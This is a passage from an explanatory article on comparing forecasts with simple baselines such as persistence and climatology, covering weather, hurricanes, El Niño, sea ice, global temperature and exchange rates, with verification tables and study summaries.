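Towards the end of the second week, even the best ensemble forecasts are only slightly better than the historical average. *WeatherBench 2* cites estimates that weather outside the tropics is predictable for about 10 days in practice and about 15 in principle. Better models would close about half of that five-day gap, and better measurements of the starting conditions would close the rest.

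### Worse than the average

Beyond two weeks, a single forecast is usually less accurate than the historical average. In *ChaosBench*, Nathaniel, Qu and colleagues scored forecasts for 2022 up to 44 days ahead. Single forecasts from physical models at four weather agencies became less accurate than the average after about 15 days. The AI models followed the same pattern, and errors in temperature about 1.5 km up were very large by day 44.

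| Forecast for day 44 | Error (°C) |
|---|---|
| Historical average | 3.39 |
| ClimaX | 3.56 |
| FourCastNetV2 | 5.11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 5.85 |
| GraphCast | 5.87 |

A forecast that looked like realistic weather but was unrelated to the actual weather would have an error about √2 times that of forecasting the average, or 4.8°C. Three of the four AI models did worse, so by day 44 their forecasts were probably biased or too variable, as well as unrelated to the outcome.

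Those three models forecast in short steps and use each step's output as the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. Nathaniel and colleagues trained ClimaX to forecast the target date directly, and it finished close to the average. Rasp and colleagues found the same contrast in 2020 with a simple neural network. Its five-day error was 3.37°C when they trained it to predict day five directly and 9.69°C when they chained together 20 six-hour forecasts.

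The developers built most of these models to forecast two weeks ahead or less, so a poor result at six weeks is unsurprising. It still shows the harm in relying on a detailed forecast after it stops being informative. ECMWF's 50-member ensemble kept some skill for 15 to 20 days, the longest of the group. Seasonal forecasts can look further ahead because they rely on parts of the climate that change more slowly, such as the oceans.

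### The National Hurricane Center's 2025 season

Hurricane forecasters use a tougher baseline than plain persistence, since a strict no-change forecast would leave the storm where it is. Their track baseline, CLIPER5, combines the storm's current motion with the way past storms moved. For the Atlantic, it draws on storms from 1931 to 2004, and it uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Decay-SHIFOR5 is the equivalent baseline for intensity (maximum sustained wind), and it lowers the forecast wind if CLIPER5's track takes the storm over land.

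*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the NHC's official forecasts with both baselines. The table shows average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for position and knots for wind, with skill scores as percentages.

| Hours ahead | NHC track error | CLIPER5 error | Track skill | NHC wind error | Decay-SHIFOR5 error | Wind skill |
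|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 51.6% | 5.9 | 8.1 | 27.2% |
| 24 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63.5% | 9.2 | 13.3 | 30.8% |
| 48 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72.0% | 13.7 | 23.1 | 40.7% |
| 60 | 67.5 | 239.7 | 71.8% | 15.1 | 28.2 | 46.5% |
| 72 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71.0% | 15.8 | 31.6 | 50.0% |
| 96 | 110.5 | 381.4 | 71.0% | 17.5 | 35.4 | 50.6% |
| 120 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63.1% | 20.4 | 37.8 | 46.0% |

Official forecasts are most accurate at 12 hours, but their skill relative to CLIPER5 is lowest then. A storm's current motion is a good guide to where it will be in half a day, which leaves less room to improve on CLIPER5. The gap between the two widens for two days as storms make turns that CLIPER5 doesn't predict. By the fifth day, the official forecasts are losing accuracy too.

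The sample shrinks from 215 forecasts at 12 hours to 64 at 120 hours. The NHC scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when forecasters issued it and at the target time, so the five-day results describe storms that lasted at least five days and don't show whether forecasters can tell which storms will die out.

In the eastern Pacific, track skill rose from 43% at 12 hours to 76% at 120 hours, and the official forecasts set accuracy records from 24 hours onwards. The storms there were also somewhat easier to predict than usual, since CLIPER5's errors were below their five-year average at every horizon.

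### A baseline as a measure of difficulty

Hurricane seasons differ so much that raw forecast errors can mislead. In the Atlantic, the error in the NHC's five-day wind forecasts rose to 20.4 knots in 2025, 50% above its average for the previous five years. The error of Decay-SHIFOR5, a baseline model that uses only climatology and persistence, was 90% above its own five-year average. The NHC's skill, which is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 31.7% to 46.0%.

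This adjustment makes sense only if the baseline does badly in the same years as the forecasters, and for the same reasons. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009 that tested this. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the yearly variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5's errors explained between 50% and 69% of the variance at all horizons.

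At five days, CLIPER5 failed to account for more than three quarters of the variation in official track error. Critics had proposed using a consensus of computer models as the baseline instead. That would probably reflect forecast difficulty better, but it would change whenever the models changed. CLIPER5 stays the same, so it can show forecasting progress over decades, but the NHC warns that it is less useful for judging the forecast of a single storm.

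A skill score can also be high because the baseline did unusually badly. Decay-SHIFOR5 relies on historical patterns, so it predicts poorly when storms strengthen abruptly, as many did in 2025. Some of the rise in wind skill may be due to larger baseline errors.

Good physical models can still produce worse forecasts than these baselines. In the Atlantic in 2025, the ECMWF model's five-day track error was 59% lower than CLIPER5's, but its wind forecasts were worse than Decay-SHIFOR5's at every horizon up to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its wind forecasts were worse at every horizon up to five days. A global model can predict the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane without resolving the small core that determines its strength. The main US global model had moderate skill on wind in the Atlantic, but its five-day track error was only 16% lower than CLIPER5's.

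### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds in 24 hours. A no-change forecast issued at the start of that period is wrong by at least 30 knots, more than twice Decay-SHIFOR5's average error at that horizon. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. Someone who never predicted rapid intensification would thus have been right about 90% of the time but missed every episode.

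The NHC measures performance with the critical success index, which is Gilbert's tornado score without the correction for chance hits, so correct forecasts that nothing unusual would happen don't raise the score. For 2023–25, the official forecasts detected a larger share of events and scored higher on the index than the computer models available at the time, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

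That comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms. A second comparison is fairer because it includes every case in which rapid intensification was under way or forecast. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models at almost every horizon. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best for the first 36 hours. After that, some regional hurricane models and combinations of models beat them, though there were few cases.

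Human forecasters have an edge here, but they are still often wrong. In 2025 they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico, and they expected Jerry to strengthen when it didn't. The NHC's two-day wind error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, above its goal of 10, which it attributes mainly to the high share of rapidly intensifying storms.

### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

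In the 2025 season, the NHC used AI models in its routine forecasting for the first time. One of them, from Google DeepMind, had lower track errors than the official forecasts at most horizons. The table compares their errors, in nautical miles, on identical sets of forecasts. The NHC figures differ slightly from those above because these sets exclude the season's first storms, which occurred before the model was available.

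| Hours ahead | Atlantic: CLIPER5 | NHC | DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: CLIPER5 | NHC | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 71.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 149.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 323.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had its largest advantage at two to three days in the Atlantic and at four to five days in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. The model's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic beyond the first 12 hours, but less accurate at every horizon in the eastern Pacific. The NHC's forecasters could consult the model, so the errors in the official forecasts might have been larger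 without it.

When Google DeepMind released the model as open source in August 2026, its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) put the benefit at up to an extra day of warning. In a rough comparison of 2025 errors, DeepMind's four-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific were about as accurate as official NHC forecasts with lead times 20 hours shorter. In the Atlantic, the advantage at three days was about nine hours.

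Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, used data from a former NHC branch chief and found that DeepMind's track forecasts still beat the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in the 2026 season up to early September. The Atlantic sample included only storms weaker than hurricanes, because the season's first hurricane there didn't form until October.

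That hurricane was Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first sent it towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One success adds little to the evidence from hundreds of scored forecasts, and people are more likely to hear about a striking success than an ordinary miss. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) points out that AI hurricane models differ in quality, so DeepMind's results don't extend to such models in general.

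## El Niño, sea ice and global temperature

Oceans and ice change far more slowly than the air above them, so a no-change forecast can stay useful for months instead of a day or two. The best-studied example is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall and storms around the world. La Niña is the matching cooling, and scientists call the cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO.

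Forecasters usually track El Niño and La Niña with the Niño-3.4 index, which is the sea surface temperature in a stretch of the equatorial Pacific minus the normal value for the time of year. An index of +0.5°C or more indicates El Niño, and −0.5°C or less indicates La Niña. A no-change forecast holds the index fixed, so the predicted temperature still rises and falls with the seasons.

Departures last because the warm water is deep and because the ocean and the winds reinforce each other. When the trade winds weaken, warm water spreads eastwards, and the warmer surface weakens the winds further. According to the US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), the top 300 metres of the ocean hold the most heat before El Niño and in its early stages. Measurements below the surface can therefore show a coming change before the surface temperature does. Events typically last 9 to 12 months, according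 to *ENSO Forecast* (2026) from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University.

### ENSO-CLIPER

Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, argued that plain persistence was too easy a standard for forecasts to beat. In September 1987, near the height of an El Niño, the eastern Pacific was 2.03°C warmer than normal. By January 1988 it was only 0.75°C warmer, and a strong La Niña followed within months. Even a forecast of a return to normal would have beaten a no-change forecast made that January, but so would a forecast that simply extended the cooling already under way.

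Knaff and Landsea's baseline, ENSO-CLIPER, combines the latest departure from average, its recent trend and the usual course of past events. They fitted a separate equation for each starting month and horizon to data from 1950 to 1994. Each equation could use up to four of 14 candidate measurements, and if none helped enough, it forecast the historical average. For forecasts made on 1 January, the equation for the next three months keeps 69% of December's departure. In the equation for October to December of that year, each degree of warmth in the three months before January lowers the forecast by 0.9°C, because El Niño tends to give way to cooler water.

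The table gives the expected correlation between each baseline's forecasts and the Niño-3.4 outcome, averaged over all starting months. Knaff and Landsea reduced the figures because the equations fit past data better than they would fit new data.

| Months ahead | No change | ENSO-CLIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 3–5 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 6–8 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 9–11 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 12–14 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
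| 18–20 | −0.29 | 0.35 |

On these figures, a no-change forecast beats the historical average for up to about five months. Its correlation then falls below 0.5. Beyond a year the correlation is negative, so a forecaster would do better to predict a departure from the average in the opposite direction.

The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 was the first major event that many groups tried to forecast as it happened. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There*, evaluated 12 models' forecasts of it. Some were statistical models, which relied on past relationships between measurements, and others were dynamical models, which simulated the physics of the ocean and atmosphere. The table gives root-mean-square errors in degrees Celsius for the two baselines and two of the better models.

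| Months ahead | No change | ENSO-CLIPER | Best statistical model (CCA) | US weather service's dynamical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3–5 | 1.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 2.06 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 9–11 | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.13 | not run |
| 12–14 | 1.98 | 1.48 | 1.12 | not run |

Six to eight months ahead, the dynamical model's error was 46% lower than that of a no-change forecast but 5% higher than ENSO-CLIPER's. None of the 12 models beat ENSO-CLIPER over the whole event at any horizon up to eight months, and at six to eight months all of them forecast half the actual peak or less. The dynamical model predicted the start of the event well, with an error 31% below ENSO-CLIPER's, but predicted its end badly.

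This result calls for caution because it rests on seven forecasts per horizon from a single event, and the scorers had invented the winning method. Landsea and Knaff also acknowledge that ENSO-CLIPER could count as a forecasting model itself, since it predicts how events develop. Even so, a test that nearly every model passes is little help in judging any of them. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of climate models built by AI agents, still sets its zero-skill line at plain persistence for horizons of up to 12 months. At the longer horizons, a model could pass by forecasting the historical average.

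### The spring drop in predictability

How long a departure from average lasts depends heavily on the time of year. In Knaff and Landsea's data, no-change forecasts made three to five months ahead had a correlation of 0.85 with the outcome for December to February, but only 0.19 for June to August. The summer forecasts spanned the northern spring, when one event often ends and the next has not yet formed. ECMWF's *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?* explains that the outlook usually becomes much clearer in late May and June, as the ocean and atmosphere begin to interact more strongly.

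ENSO-CLIPER forecasts made in spring are better than no-change forecasts, but much less skilful than those made in summer. Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders and Rockett (2004), in *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill*, tested the model on August–September temperatures from 1952 to 2002. Its skill against the historical average was about 90% for forecasts made just before the target months and about 20% for forecasts made in early April. No-change forecasts made in early April were worse than the historical average in three of the four ocean regions tested.

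In the largest archive of real-time ENSO forecasts, dynamical models now have an advantage over statistical models in spring. *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*, an article on a US government climate site, summarizes a study by Azhar Ehsan and colleagues of forecasts from 2002 to 2023. For forecasts issued just before and during spring, the statistical models' skill collapsed from early summer onwards, while the dynamical models' skill fell much less. For forecasts issued in summer and autumn, both types did about equally well.

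The starts of events remained difficult to predict. Dynamical models correctly predicted the start of El Niño more than about 60% of the time at up to three months' notice, and 30–40% of the time at longer horizons. For La Niña, the rate was 40–60% at the two shortest horizons, then fell to 20% and then to zero. A no-change forecast made in neutral conditions misses every start, so any correct predictions are a gain over that baseline. However, there were only seven events of each kind, and the hit rates leave out false alarms. *New research offers insights*, from the same site, reports that models often produce confident El Niño forecasts in spring that fail to come true.

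NOAA's *CSLIM Forecast Submitted 20260709* (2026) describes a statistical El Niño model with seasonally varying equations that stays skilful one to two months further ahead than earlier statistical forecasts. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) reports useful deep-learning forecasts more than a year ahead, though they are still less accurate for spring months than for the rest of the year.

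The past year illustrates both sides of the problem. IRI also tracks a version of the index that subtracts the average warming of the tropics. It moved from −0.77°C in August–October 2025 to −0.97°C in November–January, so a no-change forecast over those three months missed by only 0.2°C. By August–October 2026 the index stood at +2.0°C. A no-change forecast made in the winter would have been wrong by about 3°C, and the historical average by 2°C. (The Climate Prediction Center switched to a new version of the temperature data in August, which could explain only a small part of such a change.)

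In February 2026, IRI's models gave El Niño a 58–61% chance from May–July onwards, while the Climate Prediction Center still thought neutral conditions more likely than not for the summer. By mid-June, with spring over, every model that IRI (2026) collects predicted El Niño. The event is now so well established that WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) puts its chance of lasting through January–March 2027 near 100%, and through March–May at 80%.

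### Arctic sea ice in September

Arctic sea ice reaches its smallest extent in September, and that minimum has shrunk since satellite records began in 1979. A forecaster can therefore predict last year's extent, the value on the long-run trend line, or something in between. Damped persistence here means starting from the trend line and adding a fraction of last September's departure from it.

An out-of-sample test can compare the three rules on the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's monthly averages for 2001 to 2020. The trend line for each year uses only data from 1979 to the previous September. The damped rule keeps half of the last departure, the same fraction as in the unemployment example rather than one fitted to the ice data.

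| Baseline | Root-mean-square error (million km²) |
|---|---|
| Last year's value | 0.68 |
| Trend line | 0.64 |
| Damped persistence around the trend | 0.59 |

The differences are small because a few extreme years dominate the errors. September extent fell by 1.6 million km² in 2007, which all three rules missed. It fell by another million in 2012 and then rebounded by 1.6 million in 2013, so using the previous year's value as the forecast produced large errors in both years because of one unusual summer.

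*Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice* (Bushuk et al., 2024) tested 34 statistical and dynamical models on the same 20 Septembers. With the linear trend removed, the median prediction from 1 June correlated with the outcome at 0.79, and the median prediction from 1 September at 0.99. A properly scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.79 would remove about 62% of the squared error around the trend line, while damped persistence removed 13% in the replay. The comparison is rough because the replay had to extend the trend line into each new year.

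These were predictions of past years, which tend to make models look better than they are. Forecasts that researchers issued in advance did less well. Stroeve and colleagues (2014) examined the Sea Ice Outlook, which has collected such forecasts every summer since 2008, and found that the median forecast was accurate when ice extent was close to its trend but poor in other years. In 2013 the median was about a million km² too low.

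### The no-change forecast of global temperature

A trend can change conditions little over one season and still bias seasonal forecasts. Barnston and colleagues found that IRI's seasonal forecasts from 1997 to 2008 predicted unusual warmth too rarely, and suggested adding rising greenhouse gas concentrations to the models. Although these were detailed physical models, they implicitly treated those concentrations as constant.

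Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, argued for a no-change forecast of global temperature. They saw irregular variation on every timescale and nothing unusual in the late twentieth century, and so no reason to expect the recent rise to continue. When they applied the no-change rule to the UK Met Office's record from 1850 to 2007, its mean absolute error was 0.18°C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24°C for forecasts 50 years ahead. They concluded that even a perfect forecast would improve on it too little to help policymakers.

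They also tested a warming rate of 0.03°C a year from a 1992 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. From 1992 to 2008, forecasts using this rate had practically the same errors as the no-change forecast. When they projected the rate over 1851 to 1975, the errors were more than seven times those of the no-change forecast.

The longer test was seriously flawed because it applied the IPCC's rate to the nineteenth century, when the IPCC had projected that rate for a future of fast-growing emissions. Carbon dioxide rose by about 45 parts per million between 1851 and 1975, and by roughly twice that in the 50 years since. At 0.03°C a year, temperatures would have risen almost 4°C by 1975, so the test was bound to favor the no-change forecast. The 20-year error of 0.18°C had the same weakness, since most of the periods used to calculate it came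 before the main rise in emissions.

Eighteen more years of data now allow a fairer test. Every forecast in the next table starts from NASA's figure for 2007, which was 0.66°C above the 1951–80 average. The table gives mean absolute errors in degrees Celsius.

| Forecast | Warming per decade | Error, 2008–14 | Error, 2015–25 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
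| Trend of the previous 30 years | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| IPCC projection published in 2007 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| IPCC rate from 1992 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.20 |

The observed figure for 2025 was 1.19°C. The no-change forecast was the most accurate of the four for the first seven years and by far the least accurate afterwards, so someone who scored them in 2014 would have picked the wrong one for the following decade.

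Seven years is about what one would expect. Annual temperatures typically vary by about 0.1°C around the trend, and this variation alone typically makes two separate years differ by about 0.14°C. At 0.2°C a decade, warming takes seven years to add that much. Unlike the steps of a random walk, these variations don't accumulate, so the warming soon exceeds them.

Allowing for warming makes little difference to a one-year temperature forecast. For 2008 to 2025, repeating the previous year's temperature gave a mean error of 0.10°C, and adding 0.02°C for warming cut it to 0.09°C. The no-change forecast was closer in six of the 18 years. El Niño causes much of the variation from year to year, and Skeptical Science's *The El Niño cometh* (2026) notes that its effect on global temperature peaks three to four months after the event itself. A forecast that 2027 will match 2026 is therefore probably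 too low.

A no-change forecast of global temperature does badly over 20 years. For 2016 to 2025, repeating the temperature from 20 years earlier gave a mean error of 0.50°C, nearly three times the error Green, Armstrong and Soon had reported for 20-year forecasts. Adding the 0.2°C of warming per decade projected by the IPCC reduces the error to 0.18°C, although the IPCC published that projection in 2007, after all of the starting years (1996 to 2005).

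In 2007, both the temperature record and physics supported a trend forecast, because carbon dioxide was still rising and there was reason to expect it to keep warming the planet. The physics established the direction of change much better than the rate. Starting from NASA's 1990 figure of 0.45°C, warming of 0.2°C a decade gives 1.15°C for 2025, close to the actual 1.19°C. Warming of 0.3°C a decade gives 1.50°C, which is 0.31°C too warm, but a no-change forecast from 1990 is 0.74°C too cold.

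## Exchange rates, inflation and oil prices: models replayed on past data

Economists who build a new forecasting model can't wait decades for a record of issued forecasts, so they usually test it with an out-of-sample replay. For a model of the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, a replay might start in November 1976. The researcher estimates the model on data through that month and forecasts the rate several months ahead. The researcher then adds December's data, re-estimates the model and forecasts again, repeating these steps to the end of the data. Finally, the researcher compares the model's errors with those of a no-change forecast, which assumes on each of the same dates that the rate will stay where it is.

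A model's fit to the data used to estimate it is a much weaker test. Neely and Sarno (2002), in *How Well Do Monetary Fundamentals Forecast Exchange Rates?*, point out that most exchange-rate models predict no change when every coefficient is zero. The estimation can always set the coefficients to zero, so within the sample the model can't do worse than no change.

Researchers who replay a model on past data usually choose the model, the period and the benchmark after seeing how things turned out, even though the model itself is given no later data. If a researcher tries 20 worthless models, and each independently has a 5% chance of beating a no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. That model is the one most likely to be published. Many replays also use figures for output or the money supply that statisticians revised years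 later, which no forecaster had at the time.

### Meese and Rogoff's test

The major currencies began to float in 1973, and by the end of the decade economists had several models that fitted exchange rate movements well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) replayed three of them on past data. All three relate the exchange rate to differences between the United States and the other country in money supply, income and interest rates. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes that prices adjust at once, so goods cost the same in both countries. The Dornbusch–Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly, and the Hooper–Morton model also includes trade balances.

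Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound and the yen, and its trade-weighted rate, which averages its value against the currencies of ten trading partners. Their data ran from March 1973 to June 1981, and starting in November 1976 they made forecasts for one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Meese and Rogoff also tested the forward rate (the price agreed today for currency delivered later) and several statistical methods, including a random walk with drift.

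None of the three economic models, in their main versions, had a lower root-mean-square error than the no-change forecast for any of the four rates at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff suspected that the money-supply part of the models was at fault, so they tried replacing money supplies with price levels. The table gives the errors of the no-change forecast and, in the last column, the lowest error among the three modified models, all in approximate percentages.

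| Exchange rate | No change, 1 month | No change, 6 months | No change, 12 months | Best modified model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 11.58 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 6.45 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 6.09 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

A forecaster in November 1976 would have had to guess what money supplies and interest rates would be a year later, but Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual later values. The models still lost, so bad guesses about the inputs can't explain the result. However, the actual values may have helped the models less than one would expect. Neely and Sarno cite work by Faust, Rogers and Wright in which the Federal Reserve's forecasts of money and output produced better exchange-rate forecasts than the actual values did.

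A few variants beat the no-change forecast. When the Hooper–Morton model used past inflation to measure expected inflation, its twelve-month error for the trade-weighted dollar was about two percentage points lower than the no-change forecast's. The Dornbusch–Frankel model had a twelve-month error of 16.0% for the yen against the mark, compared with 19.4% for no change. With so many combinations of model, currency and horizon, some successes were likely by chance, and Meese and Rogoff found no model that consistently beat the no-change forecast.

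They showed only that no model was significantly better than a no-change forecast, not that the no-change forecast was significantly better than the models. They also stressed that the no-change forecast was inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year. The replay covered less than five years, so the twelve-month forecasts overlap heavily and provide much less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping forecasts would.

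The models may have failed because a few years of data were too little to estimate the coefficients. In a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff instead took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier studies, and tried a wide range of values. The models still failed to beat a forecast of no change at horizons of up to a year. The gap narrowed at longer horizons, and Rogoff recalls in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008) that the models seemed to do better than no change at horizons of over two years.

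### Forty years of attempts to beat no change

Researchers responded by trying new variables, letting coefficients change over time and using more elaborate equations. According to Neely and Sarno, many of these attempts failed immediately, and others stopped working after minor changes in technique or data. Rogoff was surprised that the 1983 result still held 25 years later, because he had expected models to improve as data accumulated and financial markets matured.

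He noted two exceptions. Currencies tend to rise when a central bank's announcement leads markets to expect higher interest rates, as the models predict, but other influences outweigh this effect within months. The Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars also move with the world prices of the commodities those countries export. That relationship holds out of sample, but using it to forecast next year's exchange rate requires a forecast of commodity prices.

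*Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) reviewed the literature and found that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, horizon, period, model and scoring method. Simple linear models with few coefficients did best. The hardest benchmark to beat was a forecast of no change, which was harder to beat than a random walk with drift.

In *Exchange rate predictability*, Jackson and Magkonis (2024) collected 8,413 published forecast errors and divided each by the error of a random walk. The average ratio was 1.042, so the typical model's root-mean-square error was about 4% higher than the random walk's. A model with exactly that ratio would have a skill score of −0.09 on squared error. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.23, so many forecasts beat the random walk comfortably and many others did much worse than it.

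Holding other features constant, models based on purchasing power did better than models based on money supplies, with ratios about 7% lower, while non-linear models did worse than simple linear ones, with ratios about 5% higher. Each extra month of horizon lowered the ratio by about 0.2%, or roughly 6% between a three-month and a three-year forecast. Studies in the most prestigious journals reported ratios about 3% lower. Jackson and Magkonis interpret this as publication bias, though better journals might also attract better models. If journals do favor successes, the average ratio for all the models researchers tried, published or not, is worse than 1.042.

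Even without a regime shift, a correct economic model can fail to beat a forecast of no change. Rogoff discusses an argument by Engel and West that today's exchange rate already reflects expected future money supplies and incomes. If traders give enough weight to the distant future, the rate will behave almost like a random walk even when the model is correct. As Rogoff points out, this can't explain why the models failed even when they were given the actual later values of their inputs.

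### Purchasing power and the long horizon

Models based on purchasing power forecast that exchange rates will move towards purchasing-power parity, the rate at which goods cost the same in two countries. If a currency is 20% above that level, the country's exports are expensive and its imports cheap, which should eventually push down the currency, or local prices relative to those abroad. The gap closes slowly, and Rogoff estimates that it takes two to four years to halve.

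A slow return to parity is hard to detect at short horizons. If a currency is 20% too high and the gap halves every three years, the expected correction after one month is 0.4 percentage points. That is about an eighth of the typical monthly move of 3.2%, if the currency is as volatile as the mark was in Meese and Rogoff's data. After one year the correction is 4 points, a third of the typical 13% move. After three years it is 10 points, compared with a typical move of about 22% if movements accumulate as in a random walk. A forecaster who knew the parity level would therefore gain almost nothing over the next month but a useful amount over three years, provided that the exchange rate adjusted rather than prices.

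*Reconciling Random Walks and Predictability* (Bakker 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, combines a random walk with an anchor by treating an exchange rate as a slowly moving equilibrium plus a temporary departure from it. If a currency rises by 20%, the expected later fall is 18% if nine tenths of the rise is temporary, but 2% if only a tenth is. The rate should be most predictable at intermediate horizons, because noise dominates at short horizons and movements in the equilibrium dominate at very long ones. Bakker reports that the model consistently forecast better than assuming no change for nine currencies against the dollar between 2000 and 2024.

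Engel and Wu (2023) give reasons to doubt such results in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, which studies the same nine currencies from January 1999 to March 2020. When the dollar was high, it tended to fall, so the current level of the exchange rate seemed to predict later changes very well. For the average of the nine currencies, the level alone accounted for 76% of the variance in five-year changes. By the usual statistical tests, forecasts based on the level also beat the no-change forecast when replayed on past data.

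But 21 years contain only four separate five-year periods. Any wandering series must also fall after its highest point in the sample and rise after its lowest, so it looks as if it is returning to an average. Engel and Wu simulated thousands of random walks of the same length, which are unpredictable by construction, and applied the same tests to them. The random walks produced results as strong as the real ones often enough that Engel and Wu couldn't rule out that exchange rates follow a random walk. The financial indicators they tested, such as market volatility and credit spreads, mostly predicted long-run changes less well than the exchange rate's own level.

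Failing to reject a random walk doesn't prove that there is one, and Engel and Wu note that they came close to rejecting it in many cases. Bakker's replay uses the same currencies over much the same years, so it isn't independent evidence. The case for purchasing power is stronger than either study alone suggests, because there is an economic reason to expect the adjustment and the pattern also appears in earlier data. The size and timing of the adjustment remain uncertain.

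### Why monthly averages are too easy to beat

Many studies forecast an exchange rate's average over a month and compare the result with a no-change forecast that repeats the previous month's average. This benchmark leaves out the latest daily price, which everyone already knew. Suppose a currency trades at 100, 102, 104 and 106 on the four trading days of a month. The average is 103, but the latest price is 106. If the price follows a random walk, the best forecast for each day of next month, and therefore for next month's average, is 106. Someone who predicts that the average will rise from 103 will usually be right, even though nobody can predict whether the price will rise or fall from 106.

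In a month of 21 trading days, repeating the month's final price instead of its average cuts the root-mean-square error of a one-month forecast by 27% and the mean squared error by 46%. A worthless model can therefore appear to forecast very well just because it uses the final price.

*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, surveys the literature for this problem. It lists 37 entries for studies that forecast average exchange rates, all of which used the easier benchmark. Meese and Rogoff mostly avoided the problem by using rates from a single day each month for the mark, pound and yen. Their trade-weighted dollar was a monthly average, but the models forecast it less accurately than even the easier benchmark did.

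The Reserve Bank paper rebuilt daily exchange rates for a large set of countries, using only the information available at each date. It tested six ways of forecasting next month's average, four of which used daily or end-of-month prices. The first column of figures gives the median error from repeating the final price, as a fraction of the error from repeating the average. The other two give the share of countries in which the best of the six methods beat each benchmark by a statistically significant margin. Real rates are adjusted for differences in price levels.

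| Exchange rate | Relative error, final price | Countries where a model beat the monthly average | Countries where a model beat the final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two currencies, nominal | 0.76 | 80% | 4% |
| Between two currencies, real | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Trade-weighted, nominal | 0.96 | 54% | 37% |
| Trade-weighted, real | 0.97 | 65% | 56% |

For ordinary exchange rates between two currencies, the models' apparent success rate falls to 4% of countries. That is no evidence of skill, because at a 5% significance level worthless models would succeed in about 5% of countries by chance. For trade-weighted rates, the models beat the proper benchmark in up to about half of countries. These rates behave less like random walks, which also explains why switching to the final price reduces the error so little. The results were similar when the test included only countries with flexible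 exchange rates.

The final price also predicts direction better. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* found that, in the typical country, this price correctly predicted whether next month's average would be higher or lower about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The advantage fades quickly. For ordinary exchange rates, the error was 24% lower at one month, 7% lower at three months and no lower at twelve.

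A significant gain may also be small. For real rates between two currencies, the best of the six methods had a median error of 0.87 relative to the monthly average, the same as repeating the final price. The models helped in some countries, but in a typical one they did no better than this simpler rule.

### Inflation and the choice of period

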